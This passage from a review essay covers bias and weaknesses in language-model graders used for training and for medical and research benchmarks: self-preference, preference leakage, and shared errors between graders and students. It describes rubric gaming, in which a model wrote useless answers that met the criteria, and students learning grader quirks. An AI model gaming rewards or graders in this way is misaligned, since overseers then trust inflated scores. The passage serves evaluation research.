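Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, also trained a small student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with rubrics, but their training grader, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, came from the same model family. A language model wrote the training rubrics, using physicians' criteria from the part of HealthBench outside the Hard subset as examples. With GPT-4.1 as the test grader, the student's score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 7.0 to 27.5 after training on about 2,000 consultations, and to 37.3 with 28,000. The larger training grader scored 13.1 on the same test.

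GPT-4.1 scored its own answers 13.2 and the small student's almost three times as high. Most of the student's improvement came from covering more of the rubric criteria. Its completeness score rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and its accuracy score from 24.1 to 38.1, while its communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 42.1. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to safety requirements in the rubrics.

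They also varied the training grader while keeping GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the test grader.

| Training grader | Student's score on Hard |
|---|---|
| No training | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, the student's own model | 13.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.9 |

The student improved even when it graded itself, and the improvement held under a grader from another family. GPT-OSS-20B is a smaller version of the test grader, so training with it should have given the student an advantage if students learn a model family's preferences through rewards. Training with Qwen3-30B as the grader worked slightly better. The two training graders may differ in skill, so this comparison doesn't rule out a small effect. The result is consistent with the preference leakage experiments, in which training on a grader's choices produced much less bias than training on its text.

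### MedPsy, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters

In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues at Tether AI Research (2026) used no graders in the training rewards. They wanted medical models that run on laptops and phones, so that patients' records never leave the device. They started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, wrote the reasoning and answers for the training examples. The small models trained first on a broad collection and then on a smaller set of clinical questions.

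The student was then trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions with known answers. A correct answer with reasoning earned 1 point, a correct answer without reasoning 0.5, and a wrong answer with reasoning 0.1. Long answers lost points. The last stage used mainly questions the student had got wrong in all five attempts, plus half as many that it could already answer.

The table compares the results with Google's medical models, MedGemma. The second column is the average score over seven tests with answer keys, and the last three columns show HealthBench-Hard scores under three graders.

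| Model | Answer-key average | MedXpertQA | CompassJudger-2-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-4B | 70.5 | 30.6 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 28.7 |
| MedPsy-1.7B | 62.6 | 21.3 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 24.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.0 | 25.2 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.1 | 16.7 | 42.0 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 51.2 | 15.8 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 2.0 |

MedPsy-4B matches MedGemma-27B on the answer-key tests, which is good evidence of medical knowledge in a model less than a sixth of the size. On HealthBench-Hard, it leads MedGemma-27B by 15.33 points with CompassJudger-2 as the grader, 12.33 with Llama and 15.67 with GPT-OSS. All three graders rank the five models in the same order on both HealthBench-Hard and the full HealthBench. MedPsy-1.7B also beats MedGemma-27B on HealthBench-Hard under every grader, although it scores 7 points lower on the answer-key tests.

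Vitabile and colleagues call the graders independent, but one of them, CompassJudger-2, may be related to the students. The main text of *MedPsy* doesn't identify the base models of CompassJudger-2 or the Baichuan teacher. Their sizes, 32 and 235 billion parameters, match those of existing Qwen models, so either could be built on Qwen, as the students are. Llama and GPT-OSS come from Meta and OpenAI and have no such tie. MedPsy-4B's lead is slightly larger under GPT-OSS than under CompassJudger-2, so a Qwen connection probably didn't produce it.

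A model's score depends heavily on the grader. MedPsy-4B scores 58.0 with one grader and 28.7 with another on the same test, so its scores can't be compared with HuatuoGPT-3's 49.4, which was graded by GPT-4.1.

Nearly all of MedPsy's improvement on HealthBench came from the first round of fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Under CompassJudger-2, that round raised the 4B model's full-benchmark score from 63 to 74 and the 1.7B model's from 53 to 70.33. The reported scores for both models then stay identical through three more stages of training. That would be a surprising coincidence for averages of three runs, so the unchanged scores deserve some caution. If they are right, training with answer-key rewards improved the models' knowledge but not their rubric scores.

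Vitabile and colleagues chose Baichuan-M3 as their teacher partly for its HealthBench scores, which were 6 to 12 points higher than those of two other candidates under the same three graders. The students may therefore have learned whatever features of Baichuan's answers these graders score highly. Some of those features probably reflect real quality, such as asking for missing information, but three model graders can also share a bias. Doctors' judgments of the students' answers would help settle this, but *MedPsy* reports none.

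### How far rubrics protect against favoritism

Pombal and colleagues tested whether graders still favor their own answers when they only have to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. They first used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a particular unit test. GPT-5 judged the unit-test criteria correctly about 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to mark its own failing code as passing as it was an unrelated model's. Problem difficulty could explain part of this, because a strong model's rare mistakes tend to be hard to spot. Among problems of similar difficulty, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to make this error with its own code, in the groups where it had failures to judge. When the criteria were simple written instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of twelve graders clearly favored their own answers.

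For HealthBench, the same twelve models graded one another's answers. There is no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five large models from different families as the reference. They calculated how far each grader j departed from this reference when scoring model g:

D(j, g) = [S(j, g) − S*(g)] − average of the same difference over all models

S(j, g) is the score grader j gives model g, and S*(g) is the score from the majority vote. Subtracting the average removes a grader's general leniency. By this measure, Google's Gemma 3 4B overscored itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick showed no self-preference.

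Part of Gemma's 10.9 points is probably an error that other graders share, since six of the other eleven also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points. Gemma 3 4B is also a weak grader, disagreeing with the majority on 29% of the criteria. It overrated the larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, whereas those models slightly underrated themselves. GPT-5 didn't favor the other OpenAI model in the study. Family preference in rubric grading therefore seems to depend heavily on the grader, as it does in paired comparisons.

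On the written-instruction tests, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when graders used rubrics than when they picked the better of two answers, but about as much as when they gave a single mark. On HealthBench, the bias was stronger for criteria with negative points and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, where a grader has to decide whether advice was clear or urgent enough. A majority vote of graders from several model families reduced the bias on the written-instruction tests but didn't remove it.

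Self-preference of 4 or 5 points could change the order of leading models on HealthBench, but it can't explain the results of HuatuoGPT-3 or MedPsy, because their test graders weren't grading their own answers. MedPsy-4B's lead is also larger than any self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results, and the model keeps its lead under graders with no known connection to it. Neither the HuatuoGPT-3 team nor the MedPsy team tested whether the graders could recognize the students' answers, so there is no direct evidence about collusion.

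The study of medical graders by Ansari and colleagues seems less encouraging about rubrics. Eight models scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers. The models favored their own answers by 1.22 positions with these criteria and by 1.26 positions in a test of 100 questions without them, so the criteria made almost no difference to the bias.

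But these graders could rank answers without following their own marks, and some apparently did. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can't happen in HealthBench, where a script calculates the score from the grader's verdicts on individual criteria. The marks also showed bias, since Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other graders did. Giving a grader a list of criteria and then asking for an overall verdict therefore protects against bias less than it appears to.

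An answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on average and ranked 1.31 positions higher, after Ansari and colleagues accounted for which model had written it. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, but they also have more chances to meet a criterion, and the original HealthBench doesn't correct for that. Physicians had not finished reviewing the rankings when Ansari and colleagues published their results.

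### Errors that no criterion covers

A fair grader can still give a dangerous answer full marks if the rubric doesn't cover the danger. The sample rubric for leishmaniasis gives 8 points for naming drugs such as miltefosine, but none of its criteria covers dosage, so an answer that recommended ten times the safe dose would lose no points.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into medical answers. Clinicians judged that many of the errors could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, even though the clinicians agreed unanimously about some of these types. Adding criteria helps only up to a point, because physicians can't list every possible mistake in advance. The study also tried checking answers against retrieved medical evidence, which caught some of the missed errors but flagged many of the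 original answers.

Small models may be especially exposed to this problem. Their training can teach them to cover the expected points, as it did in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, while they still know less than larger models about doses and rare diseases. HuatuoGPT-3-27B, for example, has high rubric scores but scores much lower than the largest models on MedXpertQA. We don't know how often its answers contain serious errors, since neither test measures that directly.

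The problem can be worse when a model also writes the training rubrics. Dai and colleagues had one model write an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible, and an honest answer without seeing the rubric. They counted a rubric as open to gaming unless the honest answer scored at least 20 percentage points higher. Nearly 99% of the rubrics failed this test. About a third of the successful attempts at gaming contained wrong information that no criterion penalized, and another third exploited loose wording, such as a criterion that requires only a "mention" of a topic.

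Dai and colleagues' full method repairs the rubrics before training and keeps rewriting the instructions for generating new tasks and rubrics. It raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench Professional by 12.4 points, and a 9-billion-parameter model's by 10.9, compared with training on tasks and rubrics from fixed instructions. Physicians wrote that test's rubrics, so the improvement wasn't just a better fit to the model's own criteria. The repairs probably account for only a small part of it, because adding them to a version that already rewrote its instructions raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score by just 2.7 points. Chen, Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 Chat write their medical training rubrics using the leishmaniasis sample as a guide, including its apparently reversed criterion. They then used language models to filter out 11.6% of the criteria, and a senior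 medical student who reviewed a sample of 130 rubrics found fault with only 4. Both steps checked whether the criteria were sound, which is easier to establish than whether a useless answer could satisfy them.

Physicians' rubrics also have faults. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined criteria that combine several requirements. An answer that warns only about fever gets full points if the criterion asks for a fever or rash warning, but none if it asks for both. Splitting such criteria and regrading the same answers changed HealthBench Professional scores by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations, though the six models in the study kept their order. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to medical evidence or guidelines. A high score therefore shows that an answer contains what certain physicians wanted, which may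 differ from what a guideline recommends.

HealthBench also can't show whether a patient understands the advice or acts on it, because it scores a reply to a fixed conversation. Vitabile and colleagues warn against using MedPsy for diagnosis or treatment without supervision, because it can generate false statements that sound confident. They want tests of how well small medical models detect errors, and they say clinical use would also require prospective trials and regulatory approval.

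## A dental coach and a search ranker checked by unrelated graders

The HuatuoGPT-3 and MedPsy teams scored their medical student models with several graders, but neither team tested a grader for bias toward a related student model. In October 2026, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues ran that test on small models that coach dental hygiene trainees and detected no bias (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*).

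The coach reads a description of a patient and a trainee's message, then writes feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 such scenarios in ten areas, from infection control to reading X-rays, including the trainee's message and the ideal feedback. No dental expert checked them. DeShong and colleagues set aside 200 scenarios for testing and fine-tuned two models, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the others. The six resulting models each answered the 200 test scenarios, producing 1,200 answers.

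Five graders marked every answer on seven metrics. They scored correctness, completeness, faithfulness to the scenario, relevance, instruction following and safety from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. For hallucination, they recorded only whether the answer contained an invented claim. Two of the graders, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite-4.2-30B, each belong to the same family as one of the students, and a third, Claude Sonnet 5.5, belongs to the teacher's family. The other two, Gemma-4-31B-it and GPT-6.1 Sol, come from different families than the students and the teacher, so they served as controls.

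### Two tests for favoritism

One test looks for favor toward a grader's own family. A control grader, which has no reason to favor either family, helps to show how much of the gap between the two students' marks reflects quality. The estimated favor is

[S(j, own) − S(j, other)] − [S(c, own) − S(c, other)]

where S is a grader's average mark for a student, j is the grader under test and c is the control, here Gemma. On safety, for example, the Qwen grader gave the Qwen student 0.024 more than the Granite student, and Gemma gave it 0.014 more, so the estimated favor is 0.010.

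The table shows results for the students trained on all 3,800 scenarios, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean that a grader favored its own family.

| Metric | Qwen grader | Granite grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.050 [−0.085, −0.016] | 0.008 [−0.019, 0.033] |
| Completeness | −0.013 [−0.041, 0.014] | −0.002 [−0.021, 0.019] |
| Faithfulness | −0.008 [−0.049, 0.032] | 0.024 [−0.009, 0.058] |
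| Relevance | −0.010 [−0.029, 0.006] | −0.002 [−0.018, 0.012] |
| Instruction following | 0.015 [−0.052, 0.084] | −0.012 [−0.073, 0.048] |
| Safety | 0.010 [−0.024, 0.045] | 0.016 [−0.008, 0.041] |
| Hallucination | −0.005 [−0.075, 0.065] | −0.015 [−0.080, 0.050] |

DeShong and colleagues counted a result as bias only if its whole interval was above zero, and none was. In the only interval that excluded zero, the Qwen grader gave the Qwen-family student lower scores than Gemma did.

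In the other test, DeShong and colleagues checked whether the Claude grader favors students that learned from Claude's text. Both students did, so comparing them with each other can't answer this. The researchers instead subtracted GPT-6.1 Sol's marks from Claude's and looked at whether the difference grew between 1,000 and 3,800 training scenarios. In the next table, positive numbers mean that the difference moved in favor of Claude's students.

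| Metric | Qwen student | Granite student |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.109 [0.065, 0.153] | −0.053 [−0.091, −0.014] |
| Completeness | 0.071 [0.040, 0.102] | −0.036 [−0.068, −0.004] |
| Faithfulness | −0.026 [−0.068, 0.016] | −0.071 [−0.112, −0.030] |
| Relevance | 0.002 [−0.011, 0.016] | 0.015 [0.001, 0.030] |
| Instruction following | −0.042 [−0.069, −0.018] | 0.002 [−0.006, 0.011] |
| Safety | 0.003 [−0.037, 0.041] | −0.066 [−0.106, −0.026] |
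| Hallucination | 0.030 [−0.060, 0.120] | −0.175 [−0.255, −0.095] |

Three of the 14 intervals are entirely above zero, but no metric showed the effect in both students. The rule for this test required that because both students had the same training data.

Much of the apparent favoritism in the Qwen student's correctness result comes from using GPT-6.1 Sol as the control. Between the smallest and largest training sets, Claude's average mark for this student rose by 0.108, while GPT-6.1 Sol's stayed at 0.70. The other three graders' marks rose by 0.053 to 0.057, so Claude's extra increase is only about half as large when measured against theirs. GPT-6.1 Sol also reported invented claims in 39% of this student's answers, compared with 20% or less for every other grader, so it was an unusual control.

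### What the tests could have missed

The intervals don't rule out the Qwen grader favoring the student from its own model family by as much as 0.045 on safety or 0.084 on instruction following. Biases that large would matter, because only one of the 30 differences between the two students, across five graders and the six metrics with graded marks, is larger than 0.045. The evidence against favoritism is stronger for relevance and completeness, where the Qwen grader's intervals end at 0.006 and 0.014.

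The students may also have written more like Claude than like other Qwen or Granite models, because both had trained on thousands of Claude's answers before they were graded. *Who Judges Matters* found family preference among models that had not been trained this way.

The test for favor toward Claude's students also can't detect a constant bias, a more basic weakness that DeShong and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues found that leakage grows with the teacher's share of the training text, but here Claude wrote all of the text at every training size. If 1,000 scenarios are enough to teach a student Claude's way of giving feedback, the Claude grader could favor it equally at all three sizes, and the subtraction would remove the bias. On correctness, Claude's marks for the fully trained students were in the middle of the five graders' marks, so there is no sign of a very large bonus.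 But the strictest and most lenient graders differed by more than 0.2, so a smaller bonus is possible. A better test would have had Claude and the control also mark the same two models before fine-tuning, or after training by a different teacher.

Claude also influenced the other graders, whose instructions for marking correctness and completeness included its feedback as a reference. They were told not to require the same wording, but an answer that makes Claude's points should still score well with every grader, including the controls. This could give the coach an unfair advantage over a larger model that would have made different points. DeShong and colleagues did not grade a larger model, so their study doesn't show a small model beating a large one.

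DeShong and colleagues plan to collect marks from dental experts, which would measure quality independently of any model, but they haven't yet. For now, it isn't clear which grader's marks to trust when they differ, as they often do. The rank correlation between Claude's and GPT-6.1 Sol's marks was between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on the metric.

### Absolute scores and paired choices

The experiments that found preference leakage asked graders to choose between two answers, whereas the dental graders marked one answer at a time, and this difference could matter a great deal. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers that a grader had rejected so that they sounded more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed the grader's preference in about 35% of paired choices, but in only 9% of cases when the grader scored the answers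 separately. Another test used pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well and differed only in these features. Graders gave both answers the same score at least 84% of the time, but declared a tie at most 7.3% of the time when choosing between them.

One reading is that scoring answers separately is fairer, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference, or none, into a win. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders each scored two sets of answers. The sets' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one grader and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same graders still picked winners when comparing the answers in pairs, and often changed their choice when asked again.

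But separate scores are also less sensitive than paired choices. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how reliably a single grader can distinguish between models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability with rubric scores levels off between 0.60 and 0.80 no matter how many questions the test has, while with paired choices it can reach 0.986. So finding no favoritism in separate scores is weaker evidence of its absence than the same result from paired choices.

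Ansari and colleagues used both ranking and scoring on the same medical answers, and two of their eight models also appear in the dental study. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers 0.32 positions higher than the other graders did, and Claude Sonnet 5, the dental coach's teacher, ranked its own 0.65 positions higher. But on a 5-point scale, Qwen's scores for its own answers matched the other graders' average, and Claude's were 0.09 lower. The dental result could therefore be due to the grading method. Scoring does reveal favoritism in some models, though. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, gave its own answers 0.64 points more than the other graders did.

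The dental task is also narrower than the general chat prompts that Li and colleagues used. A good answer to a question about gum disease must cover certain points, so the task may leave little room for leakage, as mathematics did in their experiments. Gemma also gave full marks for correctness to 84% of answers, which left it little opportunity to favor one student.

Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 taught the students and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded them. Li and colleagues found much less leakage when the teacher and grader were related in this way than when one model did both jobs. They also compared students of different teachers, whereas the dental study had only one teacher. This is probably the most important of all these differences, because the Claude grader had no other teacher's student to mark down.

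### One grader for training and another for testing

Developers can also prevent this problem by using unrelated models for training and testing. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (February 2026), Nahhas, Cai and colleagues did this with models that rank stories instead of writing them. Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote 33,052 children's stories, each for a particular age, moral and culture. The ranking models had to put the stories that best reflect the requested culture first. If the request is for a story about patience for a four-year-old in South Asia, a story about a girl who helps her mother make a rangoli, a floor decoration, before playing Holi should rank above a fairly generic one about a girl who waits for mangoes to ripen.

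Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored the stories from 1 to 5 for training, and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B did the same for testing. Nahhas and colleagues never used Yi's scores to train a ranker or choose its settings. Each grader failed to give a valid score for at least a quarter of the stories, which left 17,965 with scores from both.

The teacher was RoBERTa-large, an older language model that learned to predict Llama's scores by reading the request and the story together. The student, BGE-M3, learned to match the teacher's scores. It turns the request and the story into separate lists of numbers and scores the story by how similar the lists are. BGE-M3 needs less computation to rank stories because it can process them in advance, even though it is the larger model, with about 570 million parameters compared with 355 million for RoBERTa-large.

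Nahhas and colleagues measured the rankings with nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), using only the first five stories:

DCG = Σ (2^rᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 5

nDCG = DCG / (the highest possible DCG)

Here rᵢ is Yi's score for the story in position i. A story with a score of 5 is worth 31 points, and a story with a 3 is worth 7. Stories lower on the list count for less. Suppose the best possible list has scores of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and a ranker's list has 4, 3, 5, 3 and 2. The best list has a DCG of 53.7 and the ranker's has 39.1, so the ranker's nDCG is 0.73.

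| Ranking method | nDCG |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 0.615 |
| RoBERTa-large, the teacher | 0.577 |
| Sorting by Llama's scores | 0.689 |
| Small network trained directly on Llama's scores, list by list | 0.710 |
| BGE-M3, the student | 0.771 |

Llama's scores show why the separation matters. Sorting by them would have earned a perfect 1 if Llama had also been the test grader, but it earned only 0.689 under Yi. Nahhas and colleagues don't report how the teacher and student would have scored under Llama, so we can't tell how much leakage they avoided in those two cases.

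### How a student can surpass its teacher

The student beat its teacher by 0.194 and also did better than the Llama scores used to train the teacher. Nahhas and colleagues think the teacher learned Llama's quirks along with its way of scoring cultural relevance. Yi doesn't share those quirks, so they lowered the teacher's score in the test. The student has to summarize each story before comparing it with a request, which leaves less room for fine detail, so it may have kept the general pattern and dropped the quirks.

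This can happen when a teacher's errors are partly random. Suppose each of its scores is the sum of the story's true quality, a consistent bias and random noise. The noise raises some scores and lowers others, so a student that learns from many examples can average it out, but it can't average out the bias. If a teacher always overrates stories about food, its student will probably learn to overrate them too. A student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher and still have the same bias.

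Earlier work supports this account. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) reports that students learn a teacher's more accurate labels faster than its noisier ones, and can produce better labels than the ones they learned from. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argues that a student ranker can outperform a teacher of the same capacity when the original labels are noisy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between how well students perform and how closely they agree with their teachers. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to a teacher's signal, one student's score fell from 56% to 6%. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) also cites evidence that students much smaller than their teachers usually perform worse than them.

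The ranking study is a weak example of the effect because its teacher's nDCG was barely better than random order, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.322). A student can filter noise out of a useful signal, but it is hard to see how BGE-M3 could reach 0.771 by copying a teacher this poor. It may have owed much of its score to what it had learned before the study. Nahhas and colleagues report no score for it without the teacher's training, and one passage in their paper even describes the model as off-the-shelf and not fine-tuned on their stories.

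Other results are inconsistent. The student scores 0.200 above random order in the main results but 0.384 above it in the significance tests. On another measure, which estimates how soon a reader would find a satisfying story, the student scores well below random order in the main results but above it in the significance tests.

Even if the student's 0.771 is right, it measures agreement with Yi. Nahhas and colleagues compared the two graders' scores and found a correlation of 0.65 on Moral Stories, a human-curated collection, but only 0.05 on another set of stories. The higher figure shows only that the graders agreed with each other, which two models with similar training data might do even where people would disagree with both. Nobody asked readers from the relevant cultures which stories they would rank first.

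## When related graders supervise other models

A biased grader can influence another model at several stages of its development. If it selects the training data, the student learns only from text the grader rates highly. If its scores are the reward in reinforcement learning, thousands of small updates push the student toward whatever raises those scores. Developers may then use a grader's test scores to decide whether the model is good enough to release. When related models do the grading at every stage, the final test may reward the same features that training taught the student.

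### DR Tulu-8B, from training data to test

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for "deep research", which means searching the web and academic papers in several steps and writing a long, cited answer. They started from Qwen3-8B and used OpenAI models at every stage of training.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Teacher, which wrote about 16,000 worked examples | GPT-5 |
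| Writers of the training rubrics | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini |
| Training grader | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Test grader for HealthBench | GPT-4.1 |
| Test grader for ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Test grader for ScholarQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Test graders for DeepResearchBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |

A language model also chose the training questions by scoring them from 1 to 5. Shao and colleagues discarded the teacher's short answers that didn't match known answers, but they had no answer key for the long answers and checked only their format.

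The rubrics changed during reinforcement learning. For each question, the student wrote eight answers. The rubric writer read them along with the pages they drew on, then added criteria for strengths the existing rubric missed and for tricks, such as copying whole passages to make the citations look accurate. Shao and colleagues dropped any new criterion on which all eight answers got the same mark and kept at most five of the others, choosing those whose marks varied most. A criterion that divides the answers may measure quality, but it may also measure something that only GPT-4.1-mini rewards.

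The table compares the student with larger systems. The company that made the test grader is in brackets.

| System | ScholarQA (Google) | HealthBench (OpenAI) | ResearchQA (OpenAI) | DeepResearchBench (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| The same before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
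| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 38.0 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

DR Tulu-8B averages 65.6, between OpenAI Deep Research (64.9) and GPT-5 with search (65.8). Its lead over OpenAI Deep Research comes entirely from ScholarQA, where the two score about the same on content (92.4 to 91.5) but DR Tulu-8B supports far more of its claims with citations (71.6 to 43.1). Part of that lead reflects a format the small model had learned, since it cites exact passages while OpenAI's system gives only web addresses.

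A related grader doesn't seem to explain the scores. Reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1-mini's rewards added 14.7 and 7.2 points on the tests with OpenAI graders and 16.0 and 6.4 on those with Google graders. If the student had mainly learned GPT-4.1-mini's preferences, we would expect the largest gain on ResearchQA, which GPT-4.1-mini also grades, but the largest gain came on a test with a Google grader. The earlier training on GPT-5's text looks a little more like preference leakage, since it added 32.2 and 22.2 points under OpenAI graders and 15.1 and 20.8 under Google ones. But the tests also differ in subject and difficulty, and Qwen3-8B started so low on HealthBench that it had unusual room to improve.

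Shao and colleagues also replaced both the training grader and the rubric writer with Qwen3-8B, the model the student started from. After 1,000 training steps, the student's average score was only 1.3 points lower than with the OpenAI models. The difference was 1.0 point on both ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench.

Training rewards predicted test performance poorly. A version of the student trained without GPT-5's examples earned the highest rewards but did much worse on the tests. Shao and colleagues suspect that it may have learned features that GPT-4.1-mini rewards and other graders don't. A developer who used one grader throughout would have chosen the wrong model. This is another reason to use different graders for training and testing.

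DR Tulu-8B also answered 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, for which medical experts had supplied the key facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found more of those facts, but DR Tulu-8B was competitive on the quality of its evidence. Like the small medical models, it had learned how to produce a good report more fully than it had learned what a large model knows.

### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

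That OpenAI and Google graders agree about DR Tulu-8B is reassuring only if the two companies' models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, are both right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement we would expect by chance:

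κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over multiple-choice questions. For questions with n options, chance agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

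Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. Both models are right on 70 questions, only the first is right on 10, only the second is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. If they pick the same wrong option on 8 of the 10 questions they both miss, they agree on 78 questions and κ is 0.37. If they do so on only 3, κ is 0.22. An older measure that records only whether each answer is right or wrong would give the same result in both cases.

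Goel and colleagues then had nine graders assess 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader. The graders saw only the free-text answers and decided whether each was correct, without an answer key.

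Graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate graders. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. Similarity therefore accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

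Similar models may score higher because they share more of the grader's wrong beliefs, rather than because the grader favors them. Roytburg and colleagues separated this kind of error from self-preference. Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, they would have to make a model less similar to its grader without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

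### A supervisor that knows different things

Similarity also affects how much a model can learn from a supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues tested this on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They reversed the usual sizes, so a smaller model of 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled the training data for a larger one of 7 to 9 billion. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the small supervisors, trained on each task, averaged 79.2%. After learning from the supervisors' labels, the larger models surpassed them, reaching 82.5%.

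The usual explanation is that the supervisor's labels bring out knowledge the larger model already has. Goel and colleagues tested this by training another copy of each larger model on correct labels. The model trained on the supervisor's labels was right on 71.9% of the questions that this copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, so it did draw on its own knowledge. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but others probably came from the supervisor.

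The larger models improved most on tasks where their supervisors' mistakes differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Closely related supervisors may help less because their knowledge overlaps more with that of the larger models.

Unfortunately, better models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each one with models in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not have continued at the same rate.

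### Why shared errors are worse than shared style

A grader that favors its teacher's headings and stock phrases will rank models badly, but a developer can discover this without knowing whether the answers are true, because the scores will change if they reword the answers or add a grader with different stylistic preferences. When a grader and a student have learned the same false claim, the developer gets no such warning, because the grader's approval looks the same as confirmation of a true answer. If the grader's scores are also the reward, training makes the false answer more likely.

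Suppose a student model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its grader would also get 100 of the 1,000 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the grader would be wrong on only about 10 of the student's 100 errors and has a good chance of catching the other 90. If they share 70 mistakes, the grader may catch only 30. The grader's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so testing the grader alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

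A grader from another company doesn't always solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong in one collection of tests. The two models have no publicly known link. Both this study and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

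Adding more graders may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote doesn't show which one. Some of this agreement may come from questions with a particularly tempting wrong option. Such options could mislead people too, so a human check could also be less useful unless the person is an expert or looks up the law.

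### A second opinion from the same family

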